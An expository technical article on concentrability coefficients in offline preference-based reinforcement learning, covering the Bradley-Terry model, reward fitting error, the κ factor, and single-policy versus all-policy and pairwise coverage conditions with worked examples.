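# Concentrability coefficients in the theory of offline preference-based reinforcement learning

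## Learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system from comparisons that people have already made. Reinforcement learning means learning how to act from a reward, a number that scores each outcome. For many tasks, nobody can write down a sensible reward. Most people can tell which of two summaries is better, for example, but few could give either one a meaningful score. So the system's designers show a person two outcomes, record which one the person prefers, and look for a reward that fits the answers. In the offline setting, they collect all the comparisons before learning starts, so the learner cannot get new ones for kinds of outcomes that nobody compared.

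The best-known application is training language models, where the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and train the model towards the preferred kind. Collecting new comparisons during training helps, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) describes this as costly and, in many settings, impractical. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara et al., 2023) also gives the cost and delay of human feedback as the reason for studying the offline problem.

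The theory studies how many comparisons a learner needs, and of which outcomes, to perform nearly as well as another policy. A concentrability coefficient measures how well the compared outcomes cover those that a given policy would produce.

### Prompts, responses and policies

Most theoretical results about language models use the contextual bandit setting, which has a single decision. Each prompt $x$ is drawn independently from a fixed distribution $\rho$, the system gives one response $a$, and the response has a true reward $r^\star(x,a)$ that the learner never observes. The whole response counts as one action, although a language model generates it one token at a time.

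A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ of each response to each prompt, so a language model is a policy. Its value is the average true reward of its responses:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x)\, r^\star(x,a)\Big].$$

The learner outputs a policy $\hat\pi$, whose suboptimality is $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $\pi^\star$ is a comparator policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take the comparator to be the optimal policy, which always picks the response with the highest true reward. Huang and colleagues allow any policy as the comparator. This is useful when the dataset contains nothing resembling the best response, because no method can then guarantee finding that response, but a method might still match the best policy whose responses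 the dataset does contain.

The dataset consists of $n$ prompts, each with two responses and a label for the preferred one. The data distribution $\mu$ is the distribution the responses were drawn from. Huang and colleagues assume that one language model writes both responses independently, while Zhan and colleagues allow two different sources, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. The prompts come from the same distribution $\rho$ on which the learned policy is evaluated, so in the bandit setting any mismatch between data and policy lies in the responses.

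The sequential setting is a finite-horizon Markov decision process. The system starts in a state $s_1$, takes an action $a_1$, moves to a state $s_2$ with a probability that depends on both, and continues for $H$ steps, where $H$ is the horizon. With $H = 1$ this reduces to the bandit. The record $(s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$ is a trajectory. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected reward of the trajectories it produces. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, take a trajectory's reward to be the sum of $H$ per-step rewards, none of which the learner sees; in their preference version it sees only which of two complete trajectories won. Zhan and colleagues allow the reward to be any function of the whole trajectory, so the best policy may have to depend on the entire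 history, not just the current state. In experiments, the standard set-up, as described in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), is a stock of stored trajectories without rewards, plus preference labels on pairs of segments from some of them.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to rewards, the theory needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of it adopts a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The chance that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is

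$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^\star(x,a) - r^\star(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic (sigmoid) function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Zhan and colleagues allow any increasing function in place of $\sigma$ and call it the link function.

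The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response changes nothing. In the bandit, one can add a different constant for each prompt, as long as people only compare responses to the same prompt. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the absolute level of the reward, however many are collected. The constants cancel in the suboptimality, which is a difference between two policies that face the same prompts, but the analysis still needs a convention for fixing the level. Zhu and colleagues require the parameters of the reward function to sum to zero, while Zhan and colleagues subtract the average reward under a known baseline distribution.

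Under the logistic model, doubling every reward turns a 73% preference into an 88% one. A learner can therefore use how often one response beats another to estimate the size of the reward gap between them, even though each comparison records only which response won. This estimate depends on the logistic model holding exactly and on a single reward function lying behind every choice, an assumption that real preferences can violate.

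### Fitting a reward function

The learner begins with a reward class $\mathcal{R}$, the set of reward functions it considers. Zhu and colleagues analyze weighted sums of $d$ fixed features, which come from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. In practice the class is the set of functions a neural network can represent. The class is realizable if it contains the true reward function or a copy shifted by a constant, since comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant. Almost every guarantee in this field assumes realizability. Without it, the best-fitting function in the class may stay wrong however many comparisons the learner has. A larger class makes the assumption more plausible, but the learner needs more data to choose among its members.

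Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the function under which the recorded choices were most probable. Write $a_+$ for the preferred response in each pair and $a_-$ for the other:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,a_+) - r(x,a_-)\big).$$

Each comparison adds to the log-likelihood the logarithm of the probability that the candidate reward function assigns to the person's choice. The comparison adds $\log 0.73 \approx -0.31$ if the candidate scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other, and $\log 0.27 \approx -1.31$ if it scores it 1 lower. The developer then usually trains a policy to score well under the fitted function $\hat r$. In sequential problems, the developer can use $\hat r$ to fill in the missing rewards on the stored trajectories and run an ordinary offline method on the completed data.

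How accurate is $\hat r$? The proof in Zhan and colleagues goes in two steps. First, a standard argument about maximum likelihood bounds the error in the predicted choice probabilities. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho;\; a,b \sim \mu}\Big[\big(P_{\hat r}(a \succ b \mid x) - P_{r^\star}(a \succ b \mid x)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{c\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n},$$

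where $c$ is a constant and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of functions in the class. For an infinite class, a count of how many functions it takes to approximate all the others replaces $|\mathcal{R}|$. This step makes no reference to how large the rewards are.

The second step converts errors in probability into errors in reward, and the conversion rate is the slope of the link function. Where the sigmoid is steep, a small error in probability means a small error in the reward gap. Where it is nearly flat, the same error in probability is compatible with a large error in the gap. Let $\kappa$ be the inverse of the smallest slope that the link function has over the possible range of gaps. By the mean value theorem, two gaps $u$ and $v$ in that range satisfy $|u - v| \le \kappa\,|\sigma(u) - \sigma(v)|$. Squaring this and substituting gives the guarantee on which most of the theory rests:

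$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho;\; a,b \sim \mu}\Big[\big((\hat r(x,a) - \hat r(x,b)) - (r^\star(x,a) - r^\star(x,b))\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{c\,\kappa^2 \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}.$$

So the fitted reward gets the gap between two responses nearly right, on average over pairs from the data distribution. The squared error falls in proportion to $1/n$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many comparisons. For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove the same kind of bound with $d + \log(1/\delta)$ in place of the logarithm, but averaged over the pairs in the dataset rather than the data distribution.

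### The factor κ

The slope of the sigmoid at a gap $z$ is $1/(2 + e^{z} + e^{-z})$. It is largest at zero, where it equals 1/4, and shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. A lemma in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) shows that, for gaps between $-R$ and $R$, changing the gap changes the probability by at least $1/(3+e^R)$ and at most 1/4 of that amount.

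| Largest reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | κ | κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | about 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | about 485 million |

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives the figure in the last row as an example of how large $\kappa$ becomes when one option is clearly preferable. Because $\kappa^2$ multiplies the number of comparisons required, the guarantee is of almost no use at that end of the table. In the sequential setting, $\kappa$ reaches such values quickly because it grows exponentially with the horizon. If each step can earn a reward between 0 and 1, ten steps allow a gap of 10. Zhan and colleagues avoid this in a variant where people compare single actions. There, $\kappa$ depends on how much one action can gain or lose against the best available, which is often far less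 than the total reward.

The growth occurs because lopsided comparisons carry little information. If one response's reward exceeds another's by 5, the model predicts a win rate of 99.3%. If the gap is 6, it predicts 99.8%, and distinguishing the two takes a great many labels. For gaps of 0 and 1, the model predicts 50% and 73%, which a few dozen labels are usually enough to distinguish.

Researchers disagree about whether the exponential factor is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues call it an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves otherwise for the online problem. Its method keeps updating the model that supplies the second response, so that the two responses are of similar quality and the labels stay informative. The number of comparisons then grows only polynomially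 with the reward range. An offline learner cannot choose its pairs this way, but its error bound need not always include the full factor. For linear rewards, *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single worst-case factor with a weighting of each pair in the dataset by the slope of the logistic function at that pair's estimated reward gap. The paper's inequality relating the two measures implies that the new bound is worse than a $\kappa$-free one by a factor of at most $\sqrt\kappa$, whereas the older bound always includes a full factor of $\kappa$. The new bound comes near the $\sqrt\kappa$ limit only when one response is much better than the other in the pairs that matter. On this evidence "intrinsic" is too strong, because much of the exponential factor comes from which pairs the dataset contains.

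Apart from such constants, learning from comparisons need not be much worse than learning from scores. For sequential problems with per-step rewards, Ren and Xie obtain the same leading dependence on horizon and coverage whether the data are trajectory preferences or a numerical score for each trajectory.

### The data's pairs and the policy's own responses

Everything so far concerns the accuracy of $\hat r$ on average over pairs from $\mu$. But the learned policy gives its own responses, and training moves it towards whatever $\hat r$ rates highest. Suppose that one kind of response appears in one pair out of a thousand, and that the average squared error over all pairs is 0.01. If $\hat r$ is exact on all other pairs, the squared error on the rare pairs can be as large as 10, which is an error of more than 3 in the reward gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an error of 3 is enough to turn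 a 50% preference into a 95% preference. A policy that always gives the rare kind of response is exposed to this error on every prompt.

Huang and colleagues make the same point about their version of the bound, noting that the fitted reward is accurate under the data's responses but may be inaccurate for a policy that chooses others. Overoptimization occurs when a policy shifts toward responses whose reward is poorly estimated, and its estimated reward keeps rising while its true reward falls. Pessimistic learners counter this by lowering the estimated reward of responses that are rare in the data. More comparisons from the same distribution also reduce the error on rare responses, but rarer responses require more comparisons, and concentrability coefficients quantify how many more.

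## Single-policy and all-policy concentrability

The rare kind of response in the last example makes up a thousandth of the data. A policy that always gives this kind of response is 1,000 times as likely to produce it as the data distribution is, and the average squared error under the policy can be 1,000 times the average over the data. The ratio $\pi(a \mid x)/\mu(a \mid x)$ is called the density ratio. A concentrability coefficient summarizes all of a policy's density ratios in one number.

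### The worst ratio and the average ratio

The worst-case coefficient, or $L_\infty$ coefficient, is the largest ratio over all prompts and responses. The average coefficient, or $L_1$ coefficient, is the mean ratio over the responses that the policy itself gives:

$$C_\infty^\pi = \max_{x,a} \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}, \qquad C_1^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\right].$$

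By convention 0/0 counts as 0, so a response that the policy never gives affects neither coefficient. If the policy gives a response that the data distribution never produces, both coefficients are infinite. Huang and colleagues write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the denominator of the average coefficient because the reference policy produces the data in their set-up. Both coefficients are at least 1, and they equal 1 only when the policy matches the data distribution.

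The average coefficient bounds the error that a policy meets. Write $e(x,a) = \hat r(x,a) - r^\star(x,a)$ for the error of the fitted reward. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[|e|\big] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]} = \sqrt{C_1^\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]}.$$

The first step reweights the data to match the policy's responses. The second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The third holds because the average of the squared ratio over the data equals the average of the ratio over the policy's responses. For the rare response, with an average squared error of 0.01 on the data, the bound is $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.01} \approx 3.2$. Since the squared error on the data falls in proportion to $1/n$, a policy with a coefficient of 10 needs ten times as much data as one with a coefficient of 1 for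 the same accuracy. The calculation treats $e$ as an error in the reward itself, as if people had scored each response. Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so they need a coefficient defined for pairs.

The worst-case coefficient gives a stronger guarantee, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^2] \le C_\infty^\pi\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]$, but it can be far larger than the average coefficient. Suppose a policy gives some response once in 1,000 times, while the data distribution produces it once in a million, and the policy otherwise behaves like the data. Its worst ratio is 1,000, but its average ratio is only about 2 because the policy seldom gives that response. Language models can write an enormous number of responses, so extreme ratios on rare ones are hard to rule out. The average coefficient is therefore usually more useful for them, and a bound on the average error is enough because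 a policy's value is an average.

The average coefficient is also a familiar statistical distance in another form. The chi-squared divergence between a policy and the data distribution, in the convention of Huang and colleagues, is half the mean squared deviation of the density ratio from 1, averaged over the data. Expanding the square gives

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu} - 1\Big)^2\right] = \tfrac12\big(C_1^\pi - 2 + 1\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad C_1^\pi = 1 + 2\,D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

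A method that penalises the chi-squared divergence from the data therefore penalises poor coverage directly.

### The comparator's coefficient and the largest coefficient

Either coefficient describes one policy. Single-policy concentrability requires it to be finite, and preferably small, for the comparator $\pi^\star$ alone. All-policy concentrability requires a bound for every policy in the class $\Pi$ that the learner might output. The two conditions lead to guarantees of the forms

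$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\max_{\pi \in \Pi} C^{\pi}\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides constants and the factor $\kappa$.

Single-policy and all-policy theorems are easy to confuse because both can contain the phrase "for every policy". A single-policy guarantee often holds for every comparator at once. The learner outputs one policy, and each comparator has its own bound with its own coefficient, so poor coverage of one comparator makes only that comparator's bound useless. An all-policy guarantee has a single bound, determined by the worst-covered policy in the class, even if that policy performs poorly. A greedy learner generally needs the all-policy condition because an error in the estimated reward may lead it to choose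 any policy in the class.

Under a single-policy guarantee, a learner can perform nearly as well as a policy with a coefficient of 2 even if the best policy has a coefficient of 1,000. The policy that produced the data has a coefficient of 1, so the guarantee also means, as Huang and colleagues point out, that the learned policy is never much worse than the one that produced the data.

### An example with two responses

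Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, which make up 90% and 10% of the data. For a policy that always gives the same response, the worst-case and average coefficients both equal one divided by that response's share of the data, which is $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ for A and $1/0.1 = 10$ for B. A policy that gives each response half the time has ratios of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ for A and $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for B, so its worst-case coefficient is 5 and its average coefficient is $0.5 \times 0.56 + 0.5 \times 5 \approx 2.78$.

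The maximum over all policies is 10, reached by the policy that always gives the rarest response, because mixing in the more common response always lowers the coefficient. With a single prompt and no restriction on the policy, the all-policy coefficient is one divided by the rarest response's share of the data.

| B's share of the data | Always A | Half and half, average | Half and half, worst case | Always B | Largest over all policies |
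|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 2.78 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1.001 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

If A is the better response, the single-policy coefficient falls as B disappears from the data, while the all-policy coefficient grows without limit. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, use a similar two-option case to argue against the all-policy condition. Finding the good option should be easy, but the condition requires a bound that also covers policies that choose the bad one. In their medical example, records of past treatment may contain few or no decisions with a poor prognosis because doctors avoid them. The all-policy coefficient is then huge or infinite, even if the records cover another doctor's sensible decisions well.

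If B is the better response, the two conditions give the same number, and the scarcity of B is an obstacle for any learner. With a share of 0.1%, B appears about ten times in 10,000 observations. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound for problems with a single state, where the learner observes noisy rewards between 0 and 1 for $N$ choices. When the optimal choice's coefficient $C^\star$ is at least 2, every method has a worst-case suboptimality of at least the order of $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$.

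If B's share of the data is zero, the data don't determine its reward. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which one option gives a reward half the time and the other never appears. They fitted a collection of reward models, whose estimates were similar for the option in the data but differed sharply for the missing one, where the estimated uncertainty was about ten times larger. A learner with a large enough penalty on uncertainty always chose the option in the data. An agent trained on the whole range of plausible rewards tried the missing option after deployment. It did much better than the penalized learner when that option was good and slightly worse when it was bad, but it was learning from new rewards at test time, which a purely offline learner never receives.

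### Coefficients that use more structure

The raw ratio treats A and B as unrelated, so that data about A reveal nothing about B. A reward class usually links them. A coefficient relative to the reward class considers only the errors that functions in the class can make:

$$C_{\mathcal{R}}^\pi = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r - r^\star]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r - r^\star)^2\big]}.$$

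The numerator is the squared error in the policy's value, and the denominator is the error visible in the data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz step above, the ratio never exceeds the average coefficient. If the learner assumes nothing about the reward, so that the class contains every possible function, the two are equal, because some function then has an error proportional to the density ratio.

For rewards that are weighted sums of known features $\phi(x,a)$, the corresponding quantity is the relative condition number,

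$$\max_{v} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(v^\top \phi)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(v^\top \phi)^2\big]},$$

which compares how much the policy and the data vary along each direction $v$ of the feature space. Suppose that the reward is an unknown number times the length of the response, and that B is twice as long as A. With B at 10% of the data, the relative condition number for always giving B is $4/(0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4) \approx 3.1$, whereas the density ratio is 10. With B absent altogether it is 4, whereas the density ratio is infinite, since scores for A are enough to find the unknown number. This depends on the reward really being proportional to length. It also depends on having scores, because comparisons of A with itself would reveal nothing about the number.

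The guarantees of Zhu and colleagues for weighted-sum rewards use a feature-based coefficient of this kind. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it improves on density ratios for such rewards. Their own guarantee covers general policy classes but uses the average density ratio. They write that their proof technique does not appear to allow coefficients that reflect the structure of the policy class.

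Clipping can also reduce the sample requirement in problems with many states. In the monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) cap the comparator's probability of each state-action pair at $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of states, before dividing by the data's probability. For example, suppose there are 100 states with two actions each, the data is spread evenly over all 200 pairs, and the optimal policy spends all its time on one pair. The ordinary worst-case coefficient is 200, and the clipped one is $0.01/0.005 = 2$. The sample requirement is proportional to the number of states times the coefficient, so clipping reduces it a hundredfold here. Clipping has no effect when there is only one state, because the cap is then 1.

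Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, object to the worst-case ratio for a related reason. The comparator may have a large ratio at one state-action pair and small ratios at nearly all others. Their bound sums a term for each pair, weighted by how often the comparator visits it and how variable the outcome is, so a large ratio at a pair the comparator rarely visits adds little to the bound.

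The all-policy condition also weakens if the class is smaller. A learner that picks the highest-scoring response under some function in $\mathcal{R}$ can only output policies that are greedy for such a function, so only those policies need coverage. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluates each reward function through its greedy policy in this way. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses but the class has only five functions. At most five responses can rank first, and data spread evenly over those five give a coefficient of at most 5, even if the other 995 never appear. In the A and B example, the restriction helps only if every function in the class ranks A first. Otherwise the learner could still output the policy that always gives B, and the maximum would remain 10.

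For any policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$, these quantities fall into an order:

$$C_{\mathcal{R}}^{\pi} \;\le\; C_1^{\pi} \;\le\; C_\infty^{\pi} \;\le\; \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} C_\infty^{\pi'} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\min_{x,a} \mu(a \mid x)}.$$

A bound on any of these terms implies a bound on every term to its left, but not in general on those to its right. The last term corresponds to uniform coverage, which requires the data distribution to give every response at least some minimum probability. The relative condition number lies between $C_{\mathcal{R}}^\pi$ and $C_\infty^\pi$, and it can be larger or smaller than $C_1^\pi$. If the class is realizable, covering only the greedy policies also covers the optimal policy, which is greedy for the true reward, but it need not cover any other comparator.

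### Where the two conditions came from

Both conditions come from reinforcement learning with observed rewards, where offline learning used to be called batch reinforcement learning. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, credit the original definition of concentrability to Rémi Munos in 2003 and give a simplified version. Their version takes every distribution over states and actions that some policy can reach after some number of steps, and requires its ratio to the data distribution to be at most a constant $C$ everywhere. The number of samples their guarantees require grows in proportion to $C$.

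All-policy concentrability was known to be a demanding condition. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) calls it a severe limitation that constants of this type can be infinite, for example when the environment is deterministic. Chen and Jiang proved that, without restrictions on how the environment moves between states, even the most favourable data distribution cannot guarantee learning from polynomially many samples. A tree that branches two ways at each of 20 steps has over a million endpoints, and for each there is a policy that always reaches it. Any dataset must give some endpoint a share below one in a million, so the all-policy coefficient exceeds a million, but data collected along the best path would have a single-policy coefficient of 1.

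Researchers had ranked concentrability coefficients by strength well before offline methods could use the weaker ones. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) sets out a hierarchy, and *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states the criterion behind it: one coefficient is strictly better than another if it is finite whenever the other is, and is also finite in some problem where the other is infinite. The optimal policy's own coefficient ranked best. But according to Rashidinejad and colleagues, only some online algorithms, which collect new data as they learn, had guarantees under it.

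In 2020, Liu and colleagues moved towards the offline case with a method that ignores poorly covered states and actions and competes with the best policy that mostly avoids them. Rashidinejad and colleagues then used the single-policy coefficient to measure a dataset's quality. They define $C^\pi$ as the smallest upper bound on the ratio of the policy's occupancy to the data distribution. Occupancy is the share of time, weighted towards earlier steps, that the policy spends taking each action in each state. In a single-decision problem with prompts drawn from the same source as in the data, $C^\pi$ reduces to $C_\infty^\pi$.

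They wanted one number to connect two existing theories. A coefficient of 1 means that an expert produced the data and imitation is enough, whereas uniform coverage keeps the coefficient below one divided by the smallest share. For problems with a single decision and $S \ge 2$ states, they proved that the best achievable suboptimality is, up to logarithmic factors, of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^\star - 1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}.$$

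With 100 states and 10,000 samples, this is about 0.01 for expert data and about 0.1 for a coefficient of 2. Guarantees for large problems still required either all-policy coverage or a condition on the function class stronger than realizability. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) removed both requirements with an algorithm that needs only realizability and single-policy concentrability.

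### Why the best policy's coefficient stays unknown

In the A and B example, the optimal policy's coefficient is one divided by the better response's share. Computing it requires knowing which response is better, which is what the learner is trying to find out. If the data never contain B, the coefficient is 1 if A is better and infinite if B is, and the dataset looks the same either way. If B's share is 0.1%, a dataset of 500 observations has about a 61% chance of containing no B, and the coefficient could be 1.001 or 1,000. The learner could compute the coefficient with enough data to identify the better response, but would no longer need it.

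The coefficient of a given policy is easier to estimate. If a language model wrote the data, one can sample responses from the policy, compute both models' probabilities for each and average the ratios. This estimate can miss rare responses with extreme ratios. For the policy described earlier with an average ratio of about 2, a sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of missing the rare one, and the estimate is then near 1. If nobody knows the data distribution, as with records of doctors' decisions, the analyst must estimate it first, and the guarantee of Liu and colleagues worsens with the error in that estimate. In sequential problems, occupancy also depends on how the environment responds to the policy, which the learner may not know.

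Many single-policy guarantees hold even when the coefficient is unknown. Chen and colleagues stress in their monograph that their pessimistic algorithms need fewer samples when the data cover the optimal policy well, without being given the coefficient. Knowing it would still sometimes help in choosing a method. If the best response makes up more than half the data, picking the most frequent response works extremely well. With a share of 90% and 20 observations, Rashidinejad and colleagues bound this rule's expected suboptimality at about 0.00004. If the best response is in the minority, the same rule can fail completely. Rashidinejad and colleagues also proved that no single setting of their pessimistic algorithm for this problem is optimal both for coefficients below 2 and for larger ones.

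The best strength for Huang and colleagues' chi-squared penalty similarly depends on the unknown coefficient. Choosing the strength independently of the coefficient replaces $C^{\pi^\star}$ by its square in the bound, so matching a comparator with a coefficient of 10 takes ten times as much data as with the best setting.

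## What pairs of responses must cover

The density ratio is defined for individual responses, but comparisons give information only about differences in reward. Coverage in comparison data therefore depends on which responses people compared with each other, as well as on how often each response appeared.

The constant that comparisons leave unknown cancels out of the suboptimality, but it matters when the goal is an absolute level of reward. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) considers a learner that must keep the average of a second reward above a fixed threshold. Adding a function of the prompt to that reward leaves every preference unchanged but can change its average, so the threshold has no definite meaning until the reward's zero point is fixed by other means.

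### The coefficient term by term

Zhan and colleagues define a concentrability coefficient for differences in reward. Their definition is for pairs of whole trajectories, and Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, restate it for prompts and responses. Write $g_r(x,a,b) = r(x,a) - r(x,b)$ for the reward gap between two responses under a candidate reward function $r$, and $g^\star$ for the true gap. Let $\mu_{\text{pair}}$ be the distribution of the prompts and response pairs in the data, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ the baseline distribution. Then

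$$C_r(\mathcal{R}, \pi^\star, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; a \sim \pi^\star,\; b \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[g^\star(x,a,b) - g_r(x,a,b)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(x,a,b) \sim \mu_{\text{pair}}}\big[\big(g^\star(x,a,b) - g_r(x,a,b)\big)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

The numerator is the amount by which $r$ understates the comparator's advantage over the baseline, which is the average true reward gap between their responses to the same prompt. The denominator is the root-mean-square error of $r$ on the reward gaps between responses that people compared, and maximum-likelihood fitting keeps this error small. The supremum is the most that any function in the class can understate the comparator's advantage per unit of error on the compared pairs.

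The numerator is signed because the learners analyzed with this coefficient may reject a good policy if a candidate reward understates the comparator's advantage, but not if it overstates it. The maximum with zero covers the case in which no function in the class understates the advantage.

In the earlier example, A makes up 90% of the responses and B 10%. Suppose the two responses in each pair are drawn independently, the comparator always gives B, and the baseline is the data's own mix. Suppose also that the candidate reward is correct for A and too low by 1 for B. The comparator's value is then too low by 1 and the baseline's by 0.1, so the numerator is 0.9. A and B appear together in 18% of the pairs, and the other 82% compare a response with itself, so the denominator is $\sqrt{0.18} \approx 0.42$. The ratio is about 2.1.

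The coefficients in the previous section appear under the square root in a guarantee, but $C_r$ appears outside it, so the comparable quantity is $C_r^2$, which is 4.5 here.

### How density ratios bound the coefficient

Suppose that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and that the baseline is $\mu_1$. Write $D = g^\star - g_r$ for the error in a gap. Jensen's inequality says that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, which gives the first step below. The second is a change of measure:

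$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^\star,\, b \sim \mu_1}[D]\Big)^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^\star,\, b \sim \mu_1}[D^2] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu_0,\, b \sim \mu_1}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(a \mid x)}{\mu_0(a \mid x)}\, D^2\right] \;\le\; C_\infty^{\pi^\star}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu_0,\, b \sim \mu_1}[D^2].$$

Dividing by the last expectation gives $C_r \le \sqrt{C_\infty^{\pi^\star}}$, where the density ratio is taken against $\mu_0$. With this baseline, the second response has the distribution $\mu_1$ in both the numerator and the denominator, so only the first response needs reweighting. Using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality instead of Jensen's replaces the worst-case coefficient with the average coefficient $C_1^{\pi^\star}$.

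If both responses come from the same distribution $\mu$, the bound improves further. The numerator is then the difference between the average error under the comparator and under the data. Lee and colleagues show, for policies that always give the same response to a prompt, that this difference is at most $\sqrt{C_1^{\pi^\star} - 1}$ times the standard deviation of the error over the data's responses, and the same argument works for other policies. They also use the identity that the mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so the denominator is $\sqrt 2$ times the same standard deviation. Dividing one by the other gives

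$$C_r^2 \;\le\; \frac{C_1^{\pi^\star} - 1}{2} \;=\; D_{\chi^2}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \mu).$$

The two sides are equal when the class contains every function. In the A and B example, the policy that always gives B has an average density ratio of 10, so the value is $(10-1)/2 = 4.5$, as found above. Despite the factor of one half, learning from comparisons does not take less data than learning from scores, because each comparison uses two responses and its one-bit label introduces the factor $\kappa$.

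### Linear rewards

If the reward is a weighted sum $\theta^\top \phi(x,a)$ of known features, the relevant quantity is the covariance of the feature differences in the $n$ compared pairs, which Zhu and colleagues use throughout their analysis:

$$\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big(\phi(x_i,a_i) - \phi(x_i,b_i)\big)\big(\phi(x_i,a_i) - \phi(x_i,b_i)\big)^\top.$$

Let $u = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\phi]$ be the difference between the average features of the comparator and of the baseline. Zhan and colleagues write the resulting coefficient as

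$$C_{\text{lin}} = \sqrt{u^\top \Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}^{-1} u} = \max_{v} \frac{v^\top u}{\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} v}}.$$

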